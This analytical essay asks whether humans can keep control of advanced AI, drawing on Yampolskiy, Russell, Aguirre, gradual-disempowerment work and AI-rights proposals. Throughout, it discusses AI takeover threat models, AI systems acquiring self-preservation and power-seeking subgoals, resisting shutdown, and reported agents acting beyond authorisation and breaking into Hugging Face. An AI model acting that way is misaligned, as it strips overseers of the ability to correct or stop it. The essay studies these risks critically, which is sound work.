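Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes four types of control by what a self-driving car would do if a passenger told it to stop.

| Type of control | What the car does | What the passenger still settles |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | That it stops, and exactly when and where |
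| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | That it stops soon |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop | The need that the car tries to meet |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at the gym, because a workout would be good for the passenger | Nothing |

He adds a fifth type, the hybrid, in which human and AI form a single entity. He doesn't apply the car example to this type, but the wish to stop and the braking would both come from the same joined mind, so no one would give or obey a command. Yampolskiy expects the AI part to keep improving while the brain stays the same, so that the brain becomes a bottleneck and the joint system eventually drops it, openly or in effect. In the car, the AI part would then brake, or decide not to, before the human part had finished forming the wish to stop.

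The types in the table describe how freely the car interprets its passenger, which isn't quite the same as who controls it, even though the passenger's say seems to fade gradually down the table. If the passenger says at the rest stop, "No, I feel ill, stop right here," and the car does so, the passenger had control all along and was only spared the trouble of explaining. The same goes for the gym. Someone who lets a chauffeur choose every destination is still in control if the chauffeur turns round when told to. The passenger loses control when the car stops obeying such corrections, or when it has become so persuasive that the passenger never gives one.

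The explicit car would be the worst of the four to ride in, so there is a good reason for each step down the table. Yampolskiy doesn't want literal obedience either, because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. He concludes that people can keep control or let an AI have it, but neither option gives them both control and safety.

This is a very demanding standard. He writes that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety", and by that standard people have never controlled nuclear weapons. His argument does show that it matters which people are in control. For example, a car that obeys any passenger is out of its manufacturer's control, and perhaps out of the traffic authority's.

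### What it means to be controlled

Party A controls party B in some matter when A can determine what B does or what happens to B, and B can't refuse, replace or escape A without unbearable consequences. A can have this control in at least four ways.

The simplest form of control is command, where the controller gives orders and can enforce them. A second is dependence, where the controller supplies something the other party can't do without and so can set the terms. A third is manipulation, where the controller shapes what the other party believes or wants, so that they make the choices the controller prefers and still feel free. In the fourth, the controller could interfere at any time but happens not to. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination and count it as a lack of freedom even under a kind master, because the master could stop being kind.

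The fourth case is easy to miss in writing about AI. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms of disempowerment from Bales (2024): AI systems actively exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. An AI system with unused power over people would fit none of these neatly, at least until it used that power.

The definition fits ordinary cases. A flight crew relies on the autopilot for much of a flight, but it doesn't control them, because a pilot can disconnect it and fly by hand. If pilots forgot how to fly, they could still disconnect the autopilot, but doing so would no longer give them control. Chin and colleagues list this loss of skill after long use of AI among the ways people lose control.

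The opposite case is a child king, who holds the title while a regent makes the decisions in his name. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that, likewise, people who nominally control AI but can't exercise that control have lost it. The king is still better off than humanity would be under a superintelligent steward, because other adults watch the regent and the king eventually grows up.

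A pet's owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. The pet therefore lives at the owner's discretion, like the horse and the dog in Butler's comparison, though it may live very well and have some influence, as a cat does when it wakes its owner at dawn.

A social media feed is the hardest case because it gives no orders and users can close the app. Yet Chin and colleagues describe recommendation systems that shape how people see the world and lead some of them to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. If the feed changes what a person wants, that person is less likely to want to leave. The feed then controls such users to some degree in the matters it affects, though it needs no mind or ambition to do so. A company chose what the feed maximises, so other people also partly control the users.

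*Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an online essay, takes this case to its extreme. It argues that a superintelligence that understood people better than they understand themselves could bring about any outcome it wanted, so every human choice would be "predetermined". This would be true even of an aligned system, which might let people keep feeling that they choose. The essay relies too heavily on prediction. A friend who knows what someone will order in a restaurant doesn't control the order, but would if they picked the restaurant and rewrote the menu to get a particular result. Still, a system that advised everyone about everything could hardly avoid affecting what they chose, and if it could foresee the effects, it would in some sense be choosing them.

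### The gorilla comparison and the argument from capability

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but the human line became more intelligent, and what happens to gorillas now depends on people. They depend on people even though most people wish them no harm and some pay for parks and rangers to protect them. Russell calls the same situation for humans the gorilla problem. In a definition from Yampolskiy's collection, the problem is whether people can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of much greater intelligence.

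The gorilla comparison illustrates what it would be like to be the less capable party, but it is weaker as a prediction. Humans can design and test AI systems, decide when to release them and discuss the matter beforehand, none of which gorillas could do with humans. Also, a single unarmed person doesn't control gorillas. Human power over them comes from language, tools and knowledge that millions of people built up over generations. To control humans, an AI system would therefore have to outdo human institutions, which is harder than outdoing any one person, though many copies of a system working together might manage it.

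Capability in a narrow field isn't enough to give an AI system control. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for decades, but they don't control anyone. Aguirre (2023) explains why in *Keep the Future Human*, where he describes full artificial general intelligence as a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He thought existing systems might be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that machines with all three could replace them outright.

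AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* spells out how capability could turn into control:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. The systems can often take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
4. With AI systems making most decisions, people lose control of the future.

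The second step doesn't require a hostile machine, and it is already familiar from satellite navigation. But it doesn't lead to the fourth step by itself. A chauffeur does the driving without controlling the passenger, and people who delegate everything could likewise still be in control if they could take decisions back. The third step is supposed to close that gap, and it requires AI systems that act on aims of their own.

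*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) presents an economic model in which a person or machine decides whether to switch on an AI that may take their resources. In Yampolskiy's account of the model, the AI's greater power is only one of three conditions that together make control a problem. The AI must also have interests that differ from those of whoever switched it on, and want more resources than it could take from parties no stronger than that person or machine.

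Gans concludes from this that an AI that wanted only paperclips, and understood its situation, would not switch on a second AI built to accumulate power, because the second would take everything and leave the first nothing to make paperclips with. AI systems would then face a control problem of their own and might hold back from creating more powerful successors, though people don't always show such restraint. The conclusion depends on the first AI foreseeing this outcome and being unable to pass its own goals on to the second.

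A standard reason to expect AI and human interests to differ is that staying in operation, gaining resources and protecting one's goals from change are useful for almost any purpose. A system may therefore pursue them even if nobody asked it to. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told a conference that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control" (Fortune, 2025). This reasoning applies to systems with long-range goals of their own, and whether a given system has such goals depends on how its developers trained it. In 2026 several AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised, and OpenAI has cited one such incident in warning of risks that don't originate with malicious humans.

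### "Control Inversion"

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* is the fullest recent defence of premise 2. He argues that superintelligent systems would absorb power rather than grant it to their users as tools do. In his view, winning the race to build one would only determine which company or country introduced an uncontrollable power into the world, and the winner would not possess it for long.

His first argument is that control is inherently adversarial. Making a system behave in ways it otherwise would not sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, and they would lose no matter what restrictions they started with. This is persuasive if the system is already superintelligent and wants to get free, but less so for restrictions that take effect earlier, while developers can still inspect, retrain or discard the system.

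The second argument would hold even if alignment were perfect. Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her fast-growing company, so that a year for the company is about a week for her. By the time she has read a report, it is out of date, and by the time she has given an order, her staff have had to act without it. Loyal staff would have all the more reason to settle things without her and send her short summaries to approve. Aguirre's argument doesn't require the millionfold speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner, and this part of it doesn't assume any wish to escape.

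But people do control things that are much faster than they are, such as computers, even though nobody follows the billions of operations a computer performs each second. The chief executive could set narrow limits, such as a ceiling on spending, and have the company stop automatically when it reached them. She would lose much of the benefit of its speed, and rival companies would not wait for her. Aguirre therefore needs his third argument, that competition, the economic pressure to delegate and the chance that systems will spread by themselves all work against strong controls. That argument is about how people behave, so people could in principle change the outcome. Aguirre allows that there might be a technical path to a controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems whose abilities developers extend gradually and with extreme care, but he thinks it would need a near-complete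 reversal of current priorities.

Yampolskiy goes further and holds that full control is impossible. He argues that nobody has proved the problem solvable, which computer scientists normally check before they invest in a solution. One proof of impossibility he quotes is that even if someone builds a provably safe system, someone else can remove the safeguards, or build another system without any, and distribute it so widely that nobody can recall it. This shows that controlling one system isn't enough to control AI in general, but it doesn't rule out preventing the distribution. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who points out that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is, unless they produce proofs of impossibility.

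### Voters, owners and infants

People routinely direct others who know more than they do. Voters understand less about interest rates than central bankers and less about bridges than engineers, but they can change the government that employs both. They don't need to follow the experts' reasoning, because they can judge many of the results and dismiss whoever is responsible, and rival experts are usually willing to point out mistakes. Shareholders who couldn't run a company themselves can hire auditors, tie the managers' pay to the share price, replace the managers and, if necessary, sue them.

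These arrangements sometimes fail, as corporate fraud shows. They work as well as they do because the less capable party has help. Judges, auditors and rival experts are about as clever as the people they check, and police will remove a dismissed manager from the building. The manager is also one person with ordinary human limits, who needs a salary and has to live among the people affected.

Little of this automatically applies to a superintelligence. No human auditor would be its equal. An AI auditor might be, but then someone would have to control the auditor, which is the same problem Good and Schmidt encountered. Owners could still fire a superintelligent manager if they controlled the chips it ran on and could do without its services, but doing without them would get harder every year as the owners came to depend on it more.

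Before an AI system can resist, its designers have an advantage that shareholders lack. They can run thousands of tests on a copy of the system, look inside it and train it again, which no employer can do to an applicant. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, a writer named Baumann argues that aligning AI should be easier than aligning a human manager, because people have "complete freedom" to set an artificial agent's internal structure and goals. That overstates their control, because developers train current models on examples and rewards, and then have to test them to find out what they tend to do.

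In August 2025, Hinton argued that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like maternal instincts. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to illuminem, he told CNN, "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". He has since said that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

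TechCentral, which quotes this last remark, calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The metaphor is also flawed because a baby has a great deal of influence over its mother but doesn't control her in the sense relevant here. It can wake her at night, but it can't stop her from taking it for a vaccination, choosing its school or moving to another country. Hinton's remark about firing illustrates the same point, since being able to dismiss someone is a large part of controlling them.

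A mother's love, which is a kind of alignment, protects her baby, and other adults can step in when it fails. Evolution took millions of years to produce that love, and it still fails sometimes. If a superintelligence failed to care about humanity, nobody could step in. A baby's dependence also ends when it grows up. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, Hinton may be right that making it care about people is the best remaining option, and Wiener's warning about being quite sure of the purpose applies in full. Hinton's proposal would still be a way to live well without control, so it supports premise 2.

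### Losing control without a revolt

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats loss of control as the extreme case of AI behaviours such as resisting shutdown, ignoring instructions, lying about motives and trying to escape. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if no system did any of these things. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to keep them going. If AI could do what people do in them, that reason would disappear.

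The process would probably start in the economy. Firms replace workers with AI as it becomes cheaper or better, and firms that refuse lose business to competitors. As wages shrink relative to the economy, workers control a smaller share of spending, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Workers also lose the leverage of striking, because firms no longer need them to return.

Culture changes in a similar way. So far, ideas have needed human minds to produce and spread them, which has put some limit on how much they could harm the people who held them. When AI systems write much of what people read and act as companions to many, stories and beliefs can spread because they suit the machines and companies that distribute them, even if they do people no good.

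States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and rulers have often had to give them rights in return. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on machines for administration and policing can safely ignore its citizens. It may still hold elections, but it would have less to fear if it ignored the results.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People who have lost income can't easily buy political influence, a state that no longer depends on them is less likely to protect their income, and a culture produced largely by machines may persuade them that all is well. Kulveit and colleagues, as quoted by Chin and colleagues, expect people to end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People might at first lose only relative power, with a smaller share of a richer world. Absolute disempowerment is worse, and *Dimensional Characterization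 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one economic path to it, which ends with people without paid work unable to afford basic necessities.

One good objection to this is that citizens could own shares in AI companies, directly or through the state, and live on the income without working, as pensioners do today. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and is still a democracy, so a state doesn't have to abandon its citizens when it has another source of revenue. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. Many other oil states have treated their people much worse. Property rights also depend on someone enforcing them, and the argument is about what happens when the enforcers no longer need the owners.

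People might also notice in time. They can still vote, and mass unemployment has brought down many governments. This seems to me the most serious objection to the prediction that the process will run to its end, but it assumes that voters agree on the cause and that a country can act without falling behind others that don't.

Another objection is that AI might not keep advancing through all this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment. AI needs chip factories, power stations, investors and customers. A society in which most people had lost their income might have trouble supplying these, so disempowerment could stall before people had lost all their leverage. The resulting depression would be bad, but people could recover from it.

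It is also unclear who would gain the power that people lose. For a long time it might go to other people, namely those who own AI companies or run governments. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it. If ten thousand people controlled AI, and through it everyone else, that would be human control only in a very limited sense. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners would eventually lose power, because competition would push them to hand over decisions as well. This is more speculative, since an owner with no serious rivals would face much less pressure to do so.

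## Whether humans and AI could share control

"Humans control AI" and "AI controls humans" can't both be true of the same matter at the same time, but they can both be false. Logicians call such statements contraries. Neither France nor Germany controls the other, for example. "Control AI or be controlled by it" therefore isn't true by logic alone. The argument also needs premise 3, which claims that any arrangement in between eventually ends with one side in control.

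The premise that shared control would tip "sooner or later" is too loose, because an arrangement that lasted five centuries would fit it and give nobody now alive a reason to hurry. The argument needs something that would upset the balance within decades, and the obvious candidate is that AI keeps improving while people stay much the same. When people share power with one another, nobody pulls ahead of everyone else for good. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others. Nothing guarantees that people could do the same to a superintelligence. The online essay *machine organizations* takes this view of coexistence. Its default scenario is that AI displaces humans entirely, and it explores coexistence as something that might happen "at least briefly".

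### Coexistence under law and trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, made the best-known proposal for coexistence in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They assume AI systems have goals that conflict with people's and ask when the two sides would leave each other in peace. They argue that without any legal relationship, each side has reason to strike first, because the AI expects people to switch it off or retrain it, and people expect the AI to seize power. The table shows this reasoning with illustrative numbers. The first number in each cell is what humans get, and the second is what the AI gets.

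| Without contracts | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 3 by doing the same and 5 by attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by fighting back. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

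Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue. A promise not to switch an AI off wouldn't be enough, because people would gain nothing by keeping that promise. Trade gives both sides something to lose, because it adds to what each gets from peace.

| With contracts | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
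| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because it gets 7 instead of the 5 it would get by attacking. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so contracts make peace stable once both sides trust it but don't create that trust.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) starts from a similar game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack. It measures the AI's incentive to attack as the value of confrontation minus the value of peace. In the second table, that is 5 minus 7, or −2, so an AI that people trust prefers to cooperate. But if the AI improves until it would win easily and needs little that people make, victory might be worth 9 to it, and trade might add only 1 to the original 3. The incentive would then be 9 minus 4, or +5, so the AI would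 prefer to attack even under the same contract.

Economists usually answer the claim that a superior party would stop trading with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can design 100 circuits or inspect 10 bridges in a day, while a person can do only one of either. To inspect a bridge, the AI gives up ten circuits and the person gives up one. If the AI gives the person five circuits for each bridge inspected, both gain. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the person would earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their feed cost more than their work was worth, and American farmers got rid of most of them.

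Unlike horses, people own property and could live on the income from it, but only while someone enforced their property rights. In 1751, David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought that people would owe such creatures "gentle usage" but not justice, and that the creatures would have no property rights against humans. Humans might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence.

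*Against Coercion* (2026) tries to answer this by proposing legal personhood for AI, including ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it runs on. It argues that a superintelligence with these rights would stay loyal partly because AI systems would want the law to protect them from each other as well as from people. This is a better reason than trade, because AI systems could still need such protection however much more capable than humans they became. But it protects people only if excluding them from the law would also make the law less secure for AI systems. Colonial powers often excluded people in this way, respecting property among their own citizens while taking land from everyone else.

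The proposal would also require people to give up control before finding out whether the bargain held, because nobody may switch off an AI that permanently owns its weights and hardware. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) aims to reconcile rights with safety by balancing rights against each other and requiring due process, much as a state does when it imprisons a citizen after a fair trial. That may well be a decent way to treat AI systems, but whoever holds the switch makes the final decision. Humans would therefore keep control, limited by rules, only as long as the switch works.

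### Many AI systems checking one another

Another hope is that AI systems would stop one another from dominating. This would have an advantage over a treaty between humans and AI, because people wouldn't have to match the abilities of any system, and the checks would grow stronger as the systems did.

Relying on AI systems to check each other fails if they cooperate against people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI test agents went rogue and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing and sharing AI models. These agents all came from one company, and systems from rival developers might be slower to cooperate. Still, anyone who relies on such checks has to explain why the other systems wouldn't join one that turned on people.

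Rivalry among AI systems might not help people much either. In the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, and by 1795 nothing was left of it. Switzerland, also surrounded by stronger states, survived because it was hard to invade and its neighbours had uses for a neutral country. A balance among AI systems would protect people if destroying or exploiting them would leave some of the systems worse off. This again depends on what people could offer or threaten, and both would shrink as AI improved.

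### Dividing control by domain

People and AI could each be in charge of different matters. This arrangement fits the logic best, because "humans control AI" could then be true of some matters and "AI controls humans" of others.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this kind of distinction between governing and carrying out tasks. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

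Such a line raises the question of who may move it. Federal states face the same question and usually let a constitutional court decide whether a matter belongs to the central government or the regions. People who can take a domain back from AI whenever they like have only delegated it and are still in control. If the AI can decide which domains it needs, people keep only what it leaves them. The division is a third arrangement, distinct from human control and AI control, only if neither side can redraw the line alone, and something has to enforce that restriction.

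Some domains therefore matter more than others. Mills reports that in February 2026 Amodei argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. The reasoning may be sound, but whoever controls the weapons could use force to change who controls every other domain. AI development matters for a similar reason. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its AI to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. If people divided control with AI by domain, they would have to keep control of both weapons and AI development, where competition puts the most pressure on them to give it up.

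Governing also depends on understanding the domains that people have handed over to AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament in that position could still vote on a budget, but AI systems would have written the options, estimated the effects and explained the result. Even if members sometimes rejected a budget, they would have no way of telling whether they were right to do so.

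### A benevolent guardian

Under a guardianship, a superintelligence would look after people and leave them free to live as they liked. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", although Musk also supports technology that would boost the human brain so that people keep an advantage. Still, a guardian that cured diseases and prevented wars might give people better lives than they have now.

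This still wouldn't be shared control, because nobody could dismiss the guardian, just as nobody could dismiss Hinton's AI mothers. A guardian that only prevented catastrophes would face the same objection, because anything strong enough to stop every other power on Earth could also expand its own duties.

Mills mentions an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The box suggests that people would keep such a ruler confined. It would rule only if people did what it told them, and then confinement wouldn't make its rule any less effective.

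### Handing over on purpose

Humans could also choose guardianship. Some people think humans should hand over decisions to AI, because they expect AI to decide better or because they think it will take over anyway and people should welcome that.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a version of the second argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no government or organisation can act for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable, and that people can choose to be proud of their successors as they would be of their children. Sutton accepts nearly every premise of the argument for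 control but recommends the opposite attitude. His conclusion depends heavily on the claim that no one can act for all of humanity. If states could agree on limits and check that others kept them, his argument would not show that succession is inevitable.

Fewer named advocates argue that humans should hand over control because AI would make better decisions. Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Anthropic replied that Amodei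 has often advocated human control and that it trains its AI not to undermine human oversight. Amodei has written that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive for decisions that resemble driving. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, millions of journeys provide evidence, and a regulator can take a bad model off the road. But when it comes to governing a society, people disagree about what a good result would be, there is only one society to test the system on, and withdrawing it might be impossible. Passengers in a self-driving car also choose where to go. The argument therefore supports delegating many decisions to AI, one at a time, as long as humans can take each one back.

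At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, rejected handover outright. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". According to Business Today, he wanted companies to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control and to allow for competitive pressure. He argued that people should keep the ability to make decisions, invent things and shape their own future, and didn't claim that AI would decide badly. Anyone who would object to a wise and kindly dictator already accepts this reasoning, though it won't convince someone who cares only about results.

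Both companies had something to gain from the exchange. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* notes that Altman was speaking on the eve of Anthropic's expected stock market debut. The following week, Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Altman had also sounded different in February. Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, reports that he then wanted eventually to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system and thought he should be "the most willing to do that".

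The two statements are compatible if human owners could dismiss an AI chief executive. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how owners would come to give up that safeguard. In an October lecture at Harvard, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views are his own, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive "to take their hands off the wheel". If this happened throughout an economy, the result would be gradual disempowerment. Society would hand over control by accident, largely through intentional decisions that each made sense for the company making them.

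Ball rejects this future and doubts that it is close. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said in the lecture that if someone who expected it five or ten years ago had been told what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This counts against the quickest versions of premise 3. It is weaker evidence about systems that could run a company without people, since today's systems mostly can't. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong.

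### Whether permanent human control would be a mistake

The disagreement so far is about whether people can stay in control and what they would have to give up to do so. Others, including the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus, think permanent human dominion is the wrong aim even if people could achieve it.

One moral reason to share control is that if some AI systems came to have experiences and interests of their own, controlling them permanently would mean owning persons. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that if relatively liberal theories of consciousness are right, people will most likely treat the first AI persons as disposable property, because the law treats machines that way by default. But giving such systems full rights too casually would also be dangerous, because deleting one would count as murder, and even a safety test that puts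 a system in a made-up situation might violate its rights.

The other reason is practical and appears in Salib and Goldstein's first table. An AI that expects people to control it forever has little to lose by resisting, whereas one that expects a fair place later has a reason to wait.

Ball shares part of this outlook. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said his intuition was to give AI good character rather than make it corrigible, though he wanted more evidence before deciding. He argued that nobody can write down the rules of good character, any more than the rules of good language. He also found a certain beauty in the "final flowering of humanity and the birthing of the machine intelligence". But he had prefaced the idea that machines will take over by saying "I don't necessarily believe this", and by October he was telling his Harvard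 audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he called his position "human chauvinism". He allowed that AI systems might join the human conversation if it remained a human one. He can't be counted as a supporter of giving up human control, though humans would have less control in a society that relied on the character of its AI systems.

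Someone can reject permanent human control of AI and still want humans to keep control now. Humans in control can extend rights to AI systems later, when they know more about them, but they can't take power back from a stronger party that wants to keep it. That is a good reason to wait before giving up any control, but it can also be an easy excuse. Slaveholders who admitted that slavery was wrong often said that the time to end it hadn't come. Waiting would also harm any existing AI systems that matter morally.

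### Which humans would be in control

Some people could control AI without humanity as a whole controlling it, a distinction missing from the phrase "humans must control AI." If the directors of a single company completely controlled a superintelligence, the problem would be solved for them, but everyone else would live at their discretion, whether or not the directors ever used their power. Everyone else would neither control AI nor be controlled by it, but would be controlled by other humans through it. For most of the world's population, this is the most likely way for both halves of "control AI or be controlled by it" to be false.

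According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named two ways in September 2026 that AI progress could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company. Precautions against the first can make the second more likely. A government can monitor five laboratories much more easily than five thousand, which gives it a reason to restrict the most capable systems to a few trusted organizations. The Harvard Salient's critic interprets Ball's October proposals as a restriction of this kind and objects that they would end in a government-run monopoly. Ball had warned in June that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, and had argued for spreading AI so widely that every bank, university and industry had a stake in it. Wide access would protect people from monopolies,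 but it would also make a dangerous system much harder to recall.

Countries have faced a similar problem with their armies, which hold most of a state's weapons but in many places still answer to an elected government. The government decides how the weapons are used, and voters can remove it. Soldiers are also citizens and have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, which is a safeguard nobody designed. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would never refuse. As engineers get better at making AI do what its owner wants, everyone else depends more on being able to remove the owner.

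## Whether humans who merge with machines would stay in control

Premise 5 is that merging with machines is a way to secure control. Its supporters hope that people who became part machine would no longer face AI as a rival, so they wouldn't have to choose between controlling it and being controlled by it. Whether this would work depends on how closely people merged with machines and on who could change or switch off the machine part.

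### From assistant to upload

Someone who uses a machine can refuse what it offers on a particular occasion or get rid of it altogether. Both become harder as the person and the machine become more closely connected.

The loosest form of integration is daily reliance on an assistant. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), mentions becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one way to merge. Users can ignore any answer and cancel the subscription, but by then they may have lost some skills. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of merging, thinks that students who let AI do their critical thinking might experience its loss as a "serious if reversible form of brain damage". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres describes asking a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak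 evidence of how many students did it, since a few well-known cases could account for most of the hands.

Dean Ball described some wearable aids in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, about two years before he joined OpenAI. His earphones sample the noise around him dozens of times per second and adjust how loudly he hears a shout, a siren or a jackhammer. He can take them out at any time, but he can't refuse individual adjustments, because they are made before the sound reaches him. Some workers who use heavy machinery wear headbands that monitor their fatigue through electrical signals from the brain. If the employer requires the headband, a worker who refuses to wear it risks losing the job.

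A brain implant that only reads sends signals from inside the skull to a computer. The computer's answers still arrive through the eyes and ears, so the person can disbelieve them. Refusing to be read is harder, because people can't stop having thoughts, and they may be unable to get the data back once a company has it. They could switch the implant off, but removing it would take surgery.

Some implants also send signals to the brain. Cochlear implants already do this, but only to restore hearing. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, expects people eventually to expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", simulated brain cells running on remote computers. An idea from those neurons would presumably feel like any other idea, so the person couldn't recognize it as a suggestion and reject it. Switching off the link would stop new signals but leave the beliefs that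 earlier ones had produced. The link would also have helped shape the person's judgment about whether to switch it off.

Uploading is the closest form of merging with a machine. According to Torres, Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded to a computer when he dies. Uploads could protect themselves from physical harm by keeping backups, but they would have no body to go back to. Whoever ran the computer could pause, copy or edit them, and would probably have the backups too.

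Advocates often use "merge" for this whole range. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his later statement that "the merge happens slowly". Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, was fairly convinced that the merge hadn't started.

As evidence that the merge had begun, Altman wrote, "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when." He added that social media feeds determine how people feel and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If this is the beginning of the merge, it counts against premise 5. He also reports that he was becoming addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it. So he could still refuse, but it was hard even though he could leave the device in another room.

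### Keeping pace with AI

The most common argument for merging with machines is that people would otherwise fall too far behind AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued this in his 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He thinks someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on it. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than people, and no group of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it.

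Buterin also doubts that many rival AIs would keep one another in check. The share of the Ethereum network run by its leading program fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because developers worked to stop any one program from running most of it. He fears that the strongest superintelligent AI might gain a permanent lead, and that even a stable balance could leave people as the AIs' pets.

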